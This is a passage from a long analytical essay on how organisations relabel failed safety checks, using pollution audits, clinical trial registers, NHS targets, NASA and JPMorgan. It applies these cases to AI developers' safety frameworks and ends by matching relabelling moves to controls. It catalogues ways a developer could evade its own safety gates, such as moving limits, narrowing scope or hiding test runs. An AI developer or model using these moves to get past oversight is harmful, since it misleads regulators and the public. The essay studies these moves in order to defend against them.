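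That reply dealt more with whether Google had tested the model than with when it had told the public. Private testing can make a model safer, but outsiders can't question a release using a report that comes out three weeks later. In Google's favour, it published the model card about two months before general availability in June, sooner than its own explanation would have required.

Google had announced the "experimental" label and later gave a reason for it, but it had not published a dated rule exempting experimental models from a report. Nothing suggests that Google chose the label because of a bad test result, but because the report was delayed, no outsider could rule that out at the time.

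Google did better in at least one later, comparable case. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it called the model a "preview", another label for an unfinished product, but it published a model card and a report under its safety framework the same month.

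## Pollution audits and trial registers: two safeguards whose effects were measured

Outsiders could not check Google's early safety claims about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers in two other fields have measured what happens when someone can check such claims. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed how auditors of polluting factories were chosen, paid and checked, and false passes fell by about 80%. In medicine, public registers now record, before a trial's results appear, what the trial set out to measure. The registers have made it easier to detect when researchers change what they measure, but many still do so without saying so.

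### How Gujarat's factories passed their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The court had tried to prevent cheating. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But an honest audit firm could still lose clients to a lenient one.

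Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred from this gap that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

To test this, independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The results were clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a factory's boiler chimney. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the engineers found that 59% did.

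The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. If factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit at a level most factories already met, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The engineers also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a narrow pass than to measure anything.

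Across all the air and water pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

### The experiment

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. It covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system, and the rest moved to a new one with four parts:

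1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

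The new system reduced false passes from 29% of readings to about 5%. For particulate matter, auditors still reported 39% of plants just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

Some firms worked in both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the new system only looked more effective because better auditors had volunteered for it. They compared each firm with itself and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules.

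The reform dealt with false audit reports, but it did not significantly change the share of plants that filed no audit, which was about three in ten. Some of these plants had a good reason, such as a change of products that made them exempt. Others may have chosen to risk a penalty rather than report honestly.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

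Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It was mainly the dirtiest plants that cut their pollution, and many of them improved a lot but still exceeded the limits.

The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. An honest audit therefore put a very dirty plant at risk of a severe penalty, but gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to change. Accurate reporting made the gate's existing penalties take effect, and these were mild for most failures.

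The average fall depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment introduced all four parts at once, including random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements, so it can't show what any one part would do alone. The sample was too small to give each part its own group.

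The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system, interrupting a steady decline. It did not jump at plants in the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But the researchers introduced the bonus by showing each auditor how the formula scored their first-year readings, and that feedback may have had its own effect.

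The repeat measurements probably improved reporting too. Late in the study, engineers made their first surprise visits to plants in the old system. Auditors whose clients had recently been visited reported more accurately at other plants in that system, presumably because they now thought somebody might check. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

Higher income alone did not make auditors honest. Firms that worked in both systems earned the extra income, yet they were still less accurate at the plants that paid them directly. Higher fees may have helped in combination with the checks, by giving auditors more to lose.

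Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. If clients choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business. And even an honest auditor can't afford to take samples if the fee doesn't cover the cost. They did not measure this dependence, but the argument is persuasive, and it is a good reason not to copy only the cheapest part.

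India has since adopted at least one part of the Gujarat scheme nationally. The Environment Audit Rules of 2025 assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). They also bar auditors from projects with which they have personal, financial or professional links. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, a commentary, argues that Indian auditing also needs repeat audits of the riskiest cases and pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. The Gujarat results support that argument.

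### Does it matter who pays?

The market for carbon offsets has the same conflict of interest. A company pays for a project elsewhere that is supposed to cut emissions on its behalf, and the project's developer chooses and pays the auditor. Giles and Coglianese (2025) write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80% of the credits issued might not represent real cuts.

In a related study, the same two researchers examined the audits of 95 projects that earlier work had found to overstate their benefits significantly. All were on the register run by Verra, the largest in the voluntary market, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Because the researchers chose only projects already known to be bad, the study can show that audits missed serious problems but not how often audits fail in general.

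Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that the party seeking certification pays for the audit in almost every regulated industry. It argues that what matters is whether systems exist to keep auditors independent and accountable.

The Gujarat experiment gives some support to both sides. The old system had certificates, limits on repeat business and a severe penalty for false reports, but these rules were evidently not enough, because most of the plants that broke the particulate limit still passed. But the new system added real oversight at the same time as it changed who paid, so the experiment can't prove that payment by the client was the main problem. Verra would have a stronger case if independent teams regularly repeated its auditors' work and published how often they disagreed with the auditors.

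### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Researchers running a clinical trial usually name a primary outcome, the result they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Outcome switching means reporting a different one without saying so. Researchers may drop the original outcome, demote it to secondary, promote a secondary outcome in its place, add a new one, or measure the original at a different time.

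A drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat a placebo on any one outcome under the usual statistical test. If researchers measure 12 unrelated outcomes and can choose the best afterwards, they have about a 26% chance of finding at least one that favours the drug. Real outcomes are usually related, which lowers the figure, but measuring each one at several times raises it. Every number in the published paper can still be true, as with the AI developer who runs five tests and files the best result.

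Pre-registration is meant to prevent this. Before the trial starts, the researchers enter its outcomes in a public register that dates each entry and keeps earlier versions. They may still change an outcome for a good reason, but CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of medical journals endorse, asks them to declare and explain the change in the paper. Readers can then judge an open change, such as the FDA's switch from patients' decline to plaque as the outcome when it approved aducanumab.

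### COMPare: 67 trials and 58 letters

COMPare, a project led from the University of Oxford, tested whether journals enforced the rule. The team took every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015 and compared each paper with what the researchers had planned. The team used the trial's protocol (its detailed written plan) if a version from before the trial began was public, and otherwise used its register entry. When a paper departed from the plan without declaring the change, the team sent the journal a correction letter.

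*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction letter. The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published | How the editors responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
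| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, all online | Printed two letters; warned readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online | Formally corrected one trial |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Said the letters were repetitive and lacked detail |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days | Left the trials' authors to reply |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Said it had never required authors to follow CONSORT |

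All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. The *New England Journal* said it lacked space to report every planned outcome, although its papers had added 63 undeclared ones. It suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that took COMPare's trained team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* treated errors in a register as the responsibility of the people who ran it. COMPare added the missing detail to its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either.

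Editors at *Annals* made the more serious objection that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Researchers who discover a better measure halfway through a trial should indeed be able to use it, and CONSORT already allows this if they report the change. The editors also preferred protocols to registers as a record of the plan, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

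The count of 58 trials out of 67 sounds worse than it is, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. Thirteen trials, or 19%, did not report a planned primary outcome at all. COMPare did not judge whether a discrepancy misled readers or why the authors had made it. It was also one side in the dispute with the editors, but it published its working for every trial, and critics had found only two errors in 756 discrepancies.

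Other evidence suggests that switching is not random. An earlier review of 27 studies, cited by Goldacre and colleagues, found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Switching favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials where researchers could test the effect. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review from November 2026, describes a similar pattern in stroke trials, where authors tended to omit planned outcomes with negative results and add unplanned ones with positive results.

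### Heart trials before and after registration

If researchers had been choosing favourable outcomes, fewer trials should succeed once researchers have to name the outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this drop in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A 1997 law had created the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov.

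Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, but many other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin considered several.

| Other explanation | What the evidence says |
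|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with good existing treatments instead of placebos | Unlikely: 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo |
| Drug companies had less influence | Unlikely: 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or medicines |
| Fewer promising treatments were available | Doubtful: regulators had already approved the treatments, and researchers had studied nearly all of them before |
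| Ordinary care improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add | Possible |
| The institute took a larger part in designing trials | Possible: it was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials |

The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials' secondary results. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of the trials could have looked successful, close to the rate before 2000.

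The timing counts against a simple version of this explanation. The paper's condition was registration before publication, not before the trial began. By the start dates in its table, 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law, so their researchers can't have registered them at the outset. None of those 12 found a benefit. Registering partway through may still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes when they saw the results. But the institute may also have run these trials more strictly from the start, regardless of registration.

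Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot establish a cause. Null results are also common in very large trials of all kinds. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 analysis, found that 33 of 120 such trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. That share is about halfway between Kaplan and Irvin's two figures, so the early heart trials may have succeeded unusually often and the later ones unusually rarely.

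This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because Kaplan and Irvin compared two time periods, whereas Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned factories to the new system.

### Registration without enforcement

Recent studies suggest that a register alone is not enough. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, published in June 2026, reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Researchers had registered only 13 of the trials before starting them. Only 4 of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched the register and had never changed.

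The 13 registered trials were still better in other ways. For example, 92% explained how they chose the number of patients, compared with 48% of the unregistered trials. But the registered trials were also larger and more often ran at several hospitals, so registration may be more a sign of a well-organised team than a cause of good reporting.

The problem extends beyond randomised trials. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (May 2026) examined studies that track a health measure before and after a policy or treatment begins. Of 42 studies with a protocol, 31 departed from it on at least one outcome. The researchers who ran these studies gave a reason for 28% of the departures, but none explained why a main outcome had become a secondary one, or the reverse.

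A trial register only stores a dated copy of the criterion, so someone still has to compare it with the published result and be able to act on a mismatch. In the Gujarat pollution audits, engineers routinely made an equivalent comparison, and auditors' pay came to depend on it. In medicine the job falls mostly to journals, and COMPare's experience suggests that some of them had little interest in doing it.

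### When nobody can measure again

The Gujarat reform applied to a quantity that a second person could measure. An engineer could climb the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument, and a large, consistent gap between the two sets of readings was evidence against the auditor. The accuracy bonus depended even more on the second reading, because the auditor's accuracy could not be scored without it.

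A carbon offset project's benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project, and nobody can measure what would have happened. Giles told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds*, 2025) that she had counted more than 100 judgements in one audit. A second auditor could decide every one differently, and neither auditor could be proved wrong.

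Safety decisions involve some questions that evidence can settle and others that also require judgement. Anyone could have measured how deeply hot gas had cut the shuttle's O-rings, but the managers disagreed about whether the next flight would be safe. JPMorgan could compare its risk model with later losses. Whether damage to an F-35 counts as "major" depends on a definition as well as an inspection.

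In AI, a second team with access to the same model, prompts and grading rules could easily repeat the test in which the hypothetical developer's model gave harmful answers to 8% of prompts. OpenAI's view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy would be much harder to check, because the company had no robust test to repeat. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar weakness, because people in a second survey could agree with the first group and still be wrong about what the model could do.

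Random checks are less reliable when there are few things to check. Gujarat's regulator could check one reading in five and still catch a dishonest firm, because each firm took many readings. If a regulator checked one in five releases from a developer that made five a year, there would be a 33% chance that it checked none of them. The regulator would do better to repeat a sample of the tests behind every release. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors who don't depend on the companies they examine, and that pool may be small for the most advanced models.

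Pre-registration is easier to transfer, since it needs only a dated text and somebody to compare it with the outcome. An AI developer could deposit its test, limit and scope with an outside body before testing a model. A later change in the limit from 5% to 10% would then be obvious. But the text has to be precise. If the threshold is whether a model "significantly" helps an attacker, the developer could still reinterpret that word after seeing the results.

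Anthropic's abandoned promise to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model was a form of pre-registration. Under a rule like CONSORT's, the company could have kept the promise and still improved its tests, as long as it declared and explained each change.

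## Why organisations relabel failed gates: the cases compared

Audits and trial registers make a relabelled result easier to catch, but they don't explain why people relabel results. The table lists the nine main cases by date.

| Case | What failed | Move used | Who approved it | Did the original result stay visible? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1985–86 | Hot gas damaged O-rings | Waived a launch constraint six times | Marshall's booster project manager | At Marshall, but not to officials above it | Presidential commission, after the accident |
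| Columbia, 2002 | Foam broke off and hit a booster | Graded the event as an "action", not an anomaly | Shuttle requirements board | Yes, inside NASA | Investigation board, after the accident |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Estimated loss exceeded a limit | Replaced the risk model | The bank's Model Review Group | Inside the bank; investors learned in May | The bank's disclosure, after large losses |
| F-35, 2018 | 19 of the most serious defects were open | Moved them to a lower category | Deficiency Review Board | In minutes that were not public | A campaign group obtained the minutes |
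| Aducanumab, 2021 | One of two trials; outside experts rejected the other as proof | Switched to a conditional approval route | Senior FDA officials | Yes, but many records of contacts with Biogen are missing | The FDA announced it |
| Starliner, 2024 | Thrusters failed and the capsule lost control | Declared no mishap | NASA managers | The event did, without the label | NASA's independent team |
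| Google, 2025 | Nothing known | Called a public release "experimental" | Not public | No safety report for about three weeks | Outsiders noticed the missing report |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nothing known | Narrowed a security rule before a release | Anthropic's chief executive and board | The old wording did; the state of its security did not | Anthropic's own change log |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Safeguards that a rule appeared to require were missing | Read the rule as not applicable | OpenAI, including its internal safety group | Yes | OpenAI's own system card |

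Google and Anthropic are in the table because of the moves they made, and neither is known to have failed a test.

### Conflict of interest

The simplest explanation is that the same person rates the failure and is responsible for the schedule. This fits most of the cases in the table. Even the two formally separate approvers, JPMorgan's Model Review Group and the FDA, had lost some of their independence from the people who wanted approval.

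But the same conflict existed when people made the right decision. Marshall's managers were also responsible for the schedule in 1982, when they gave the booster joint a stricter grade. NASA wanted Starliner to succeed and still brought it home without its crew. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid the Critical label for Astra, but applied it anyway. A conflict of interest seems to make relabelling more likely, but doesn't determine whether it happens. The best evidence that it matters is the fall in false passes in Gujarat, although the reform there changed other things besides who chose and paid the auditors.

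Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that research gives little support to a cruder version of this explanation, which she calls the "amoral calculator" model. In this model, managers weigh the likely penalty against the gain and cheat when the gain is greater. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Another study followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years after prison and found no sign that the punishment had deterred them.

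Those findings don't rule out bias among the managers in the table. An interest can bias people who never calculate what they would gain, and in most of these cases that seems a more likely danger than deliberate calculation.

### Normalisation of deviance

Vaughan chose Challenger because she wanted to study an organisation that broke its own rules. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that the Rogers Commission's report made it look as though amoral managers had acted recklessly. She changed her mind after working through interviews, hearing transcripts and more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents.

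Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how she tested her first theory by examining the three most controversial alleged violations. She found that all three had followed NASA's rules. Members of the commission had thought "waiver" meant recklessly setting aside a requirement, but at NASA it was a formal procedure.

In Vaughan's account, engineers responded to each new sign of booster damage in the same way. They first treated it as an increased risk, then looked for a cause. They usually found one that seemed peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to show that the damage was within acceptable bounds. Most launches had no booster damage, so the fix would appear to have worked until something else went wrong. Engineers then used each judgement that damage was acceptable as the standard for the next.

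Vaughan thinks the pattern of damage made this easier. If the damage had appeared all at once, or on every flight from one cause, the engineers would have had a strong warning. They also expected some damage, because the shuttle was a new design and NASA meant to reuse it. She thinks schedule pressure played a part too, but mostly before anyone consciously weighed it. Trading cost against safety was a normal part of an engineer's job, and following every procedure reassured people that their conclusions were sound.

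Her claim that nobody broke the rules conflicts with the Rogers Commission's finding that Marshall should have reported the launch constraint to the programme manager's office. The looser reporting rules of 1983 may explain some of the disagreement. Allan McDonald of Thiokol also wrote, in a memoir cited by Aerossurance, that there was dishonesty after the accident. Such dishonesty is poor evidence of what managers believed before the launch, because people may lie about an honest mistake.

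If Vaughan is right, a rule against unauthorised launches would have changed nothing, because the launches were authorised.

Her explanation also fits the foam, which had come off many times without destroying a shuttle, and Starliner's thrusters, which had failed on both uncrewed flights. The Columbia board reached conclusions much like hers, but Vaughan worked on the report's chapters about NASA as an organisation, so this isn't independent confirmation. At JPMorgan, more than 330 breaches in four months would have made a breach seem routine to anyone.

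Vaughan's explanation fits the other cases less well. JPMorgan's new model halved the measured risk in one step, and the FDA changed approval routes within three weeks. OpenAI read its rule narrowly for the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity, so its staff had no long run of harmless exceptions to get used to. By Vaughan's own reasoning, an abrupt change should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so these cases need another explanation.

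### Misread near misses

A near miss is an event in which only luck prevented a failure. The occasions when the O-rings burned but held were near misses, at least in part, and managers took them as reassurance.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people generally make this mistake. In their first study, participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure. The raters had no stake in the manager's project, so people can make this mistake without a conflict of interest.

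In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course after some of them had learned about earlier near misses. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same failure data but left out the near-miss paragraph for the comparison group. People who had read about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

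Feeling safer after a success can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a joint fails on one flight in ten or one in a hundred, which makes the average risk 5.5%. After six flights without a failure, she should lower that to about 4.2%. But this assumes she learned only that the joint held. If it also came back burned, that is evidence of a higher risk. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of rational updating could explain their results and concluded that a change in how risky the situation felt explained them better.

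Other studies suggest the same. In older field data cited by Heinrich, Seifert and Then, people who had escaped flood damage by luck tended to let their insurance lapse. Dolan (2019) reports in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* that pilots judged decisions partly by how the flight had turned out.

How people describe the event seems to matter. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses as a reason people prepare poorly for known hazards such as hurricanes. They found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). NASA's decision to withhold the mishap label from Starliner therefore probably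 affected more than the statistics, because it left a successful docking as the natural description of the event.

Organisations can get better at learning from near misses. Airlines learn from close calls but still have room for improvement (Claims Journal, *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, 2015). A study described by Design World found that people at NASA recognise more near misses when leaders stress safety over goals such as efficiency. OpenAI treated a near miss as a failure when it paused training in September 2026.

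Near misses explain little about JPMorgan, aducanumab or the AI companies' rule changes. JPMorgan's limit gave a clear warning, and nobody there had to interpret a near miss.

### Targets and English hospitals

People under pressure can change the number or category that a gate depends on. The best-documented example comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the Department of Health published yearly star ratings for NHS trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, and a few key targets counted most. Managers of badly rated trusts risked being publicly shamed and sacked.

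Reported waiting times improved dramatically. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, asked how much of the improvement was real. They collected several examples of recategorised patients and times:

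- Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" slower times to less than eight.
- Emergency patients had to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours of admission. Hospital staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.
- Nine trusts "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records. Three of them had done so for about three years or more.

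The trolley is an almost pure case of relabelling, because the wait officially ended while the patient still lay on the same mattress in a corridor.

Some trusts met a target by shifting harm to other patients. One major hospital reduced waits for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

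Nobody knows how common any of this was. The trusts supplied much of the data used to rate them, and nobody audited it systematically. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In 2004–05, trusts reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients said so in a survey. Bevan and Hood think the improvement was dramatic on paper and its true size is unknown, but they do not conclude that it was fake.

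They also suggest that gaming spreads, because managers who report honestly see others rewarded for misreporting. But even in the worst of the studies they cite, most trusts were not found to be gaming the targets, so pressure alone doesn't determine what people do.

Targets help explain which move people choose. JPMorgan's limit applied to a model's output, and the bank changed the model. The F-35 had to have no unresolved Category 1 defects before operational testing, and the board changed the defects' category. A deadline or a breached limit also explains why a change comes suddenly, which normalisation of deviance does not. Targets explain the aducanumab case less well, because the FDA had no number to meet.

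### How the paperwork hides the failure

Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" describes how an organisation's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing what others are doing, even if nobody is hiding anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials could not study the evidence on each one. They relied on briefings from the engineers and managers responsible, which left out detail to save time, and they could challenge only what was presented.

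In the F-35 programme, for example, a test engineer reports that a pilot who ejects may go unnoticed for hours. The board's minutes record that the defect has moved to Category 2, and the programme's total of Category 1 defects falls by one. A senior official who reads the total concludes that the aircraft has improved, and has no reason to ask about ejecting pilots.

Someone with the proper authority made each entry in that chain, and every entry can be true. JPMorgan's managers correctly reported the new model's figure of $66 million, even though the figure was wrong. NASA's managers could truthfully say that the shuttle joint had a waiver. An outsider looking for a lie may not find one, and an employee who would never falsify a test result may be comfortable signing a change of category.

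Splitting the work also splits the responsibility. Vaughan notes that each person in a chain can act legitimately while together they break a rule that some of them don't know about. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers muted the line while they discussed reversing their engineers' advice. NASA's staff did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected the launch to be called off.

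Some cases involved false statements. Three NHS trusts deliberately misreported their waiting lists, and JPMorgan's traders overvalued their positions. But relabelling can work without false statements, which makes it hard to catch with rules against fraud.

### Hindsight

Ordinary judgement can look like concealment after a disaster. Two of the Challenger commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage on every launch and found that damage was clearly linked to cold. Nobody had made that comparison before Challenger's launch. The data Thiokol's engineers presented at the time included gas leaking past a ring at 75°F, which seemed to contradict their argument about cold.

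Dillon and Tinsley's results also apply to investigators. If people judge a lucky manager too kindly because nothing happened, they will probably judge an unlucky one too harshly.

The fairest response is to rely on what people wrote before they knew the outcome, such as Marshall's own rule on launch constraints, the JPMorgan reviewers' warning about the spreadsheets, the dissent of the FDA's director of biostatistics and OpenAI's doubts about its autonomy tests.

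The objection is harder to answer for Columbia. Specialists recommended the stronger label at the time, but the danger to the wing is much more obvious now than it was in October 2002.

### The cases nobody hears about

The table is also a biased sample, because cases usually become public when they end badly or somebody leaks a document. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a *Harvard Business Review* article quoted in a 2019 blog post of the same name, reports that multiple near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis it examined. That finding doesn't show how often near misses lead to disaster. If 1,000 projects had near misses and ten of them ended in disaster, somebody who studied only the disasters would find a near miss before every one, even though 99% of the projects with near misses avoided disaster.

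Studies that begin with a whole group of cases are better evidence of how common the problem is. Problems were common in the Gujarat audits, occurred at a few of the spot-checked English trusts, and were absent from the random sample of accelerated drug approvals. These studies measured different things, so an average would be meaningless, but they suggest that relabelling is neither universal nor extremely rare.

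There is no comparable figure for spacecraft, fighter jets or AI models. Part of the objection doesn't apply to the AI cases, because none of the three came to light through a disaster and two came from the company's own documents. But companies choose what they publish, so OpenAI and Anthropic may look worse than a developer that wrote vaguer rules or explained less.

### Gates that nobody can revise

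Engineers who build something new can't write every rule correctly in advance. Vaughan considers it normal for them to adjust the rules as they learn from experience. Rigid categories can also do harm. In some English ambulance trusts, the rules on which calls counted as life-threatening made patients in urgent need wait behind less serious cases.

This is a good argument for allowing reclassification, but it doesn't justify most of the changes in the table. JPMorgan could have run its two models in parallel, and Marshall could have kept the constraint until it had stopped the damage. They would have lost time or money, but they wouldn't have been left with a bad rule permanently.

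The objection is strongest for aducanumab, because patients would have had to wait years for another trial. Refusing approval would have done them some real harm, even if the FDA was wrong to grant it.

### Where the cases differ

The evidence of intent varies a lot between cases. The Rogers Commission and Vaughan disagree about much, but neither accused Marshall's managers of a plan to deceive. The evidence is strongest for Starliner, because NASA's administrator acknowledged the influence of the programme's reputation. There was an obvious motive for JPMorgan's model change and the F-35 downgrades, but no proof of bad faith. There is no public evidence of bad faith by the three AI companies, but little is public about their internal discussions.

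The technical arguments also varied in quality. The FDA's theory about plaque was serious, and Anthropic's argument about theft was reasonable for weapons but weaker for AI research. Mulloy had found a real cause of the O-ring damage but had not removed it. JPMorgan's model contained an arithmetic error. For most of the F-35 downgrades, the minutes contain hardly any argument to assess.

Who wrote the rule also matters. An organisation that owns its rule can waive it or rewrite it openly, as NASA and Anthropic did. English hospitals could not change the government's 12-hour target, so their staff changed what counted as a bed. The FDA could not change the legal standard for ordinary approval, so it used another route that the law allowed. Rules imposed from outside are harder to weaken, but they may push people towards less visible workarounds.

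OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it reinterpreted a rule it could have amended. But the California law that had taken effect a month earlier was making that rule enforceable by someone outside the company.

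## Rules and institutions that make relabelling harder

Each relabelling move changes a different part of the gate, so no single control stops them all. For example, a company that fixes its limit in advance can still call a failure "minor". The table uses the earlier example of a hypothetical developer whose model gave harmful answers to 8% of prompts, against a limit of 5%, and matches each of the developer's eight moves with a control.

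| Move | Control | What changes for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the finding | An independent authority sets the grade, and auditors recheck some downgrades | It has to persuade an outsider that 8% is "minor" |
| Waive the criterion | Independent approval, an expiry date and a limit on renewals | It can go ahead only for a fixed period |
| Replace the measure | A measure fixed before the test | It has to report the 8% beside the 3.1% |
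| Move the limit | A limit fixed before the test | It can use 10% only for a later model |
| Narrow the scope | An independent ruling on what the rule covers | It can't exempt its own "research preview" |
| Grant a conditional pass | A deadline with an automatic consequence | It loses permission on day 90 unless it has retrained |
| Use another approval route | A route chosen before the test | It can't refile the failed model as an update |
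| Never record a failure | Advance notice of every test run, and protection for staff who speak up | It has to account for the "rehearsal" |

### Fixing the criterion before the test

The developer deposits its test, limit and scope with an outside body before testing starts, as researchers do when they pre-register a clinical trial. It also deposits the approval route and the number of test runs, to block the last two moves in the table. If the prompts are secret, the developer can instead deposit a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

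This takes little time, but it commits the developer to a test whose faults it hasn't discovered yet. The developer therefore needs permission to repair a broken test, provided it reports the results under both versions.

The easiest evasion is to test first and register the limit afterwards. A developer that privately learns of the 8% can register a limit of 10% and pass. Automatic logs of every test run would expose this if an outsider could read them. The developer can also write rules that leave it discretion over the result. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI compares test scores with levels it has set in advance, but decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That lets the company correct for a bad test, but also set aside an unwelcome result.

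### Keeping the original result

A decision record works best if staff can add entries but nobody can overwrite one.

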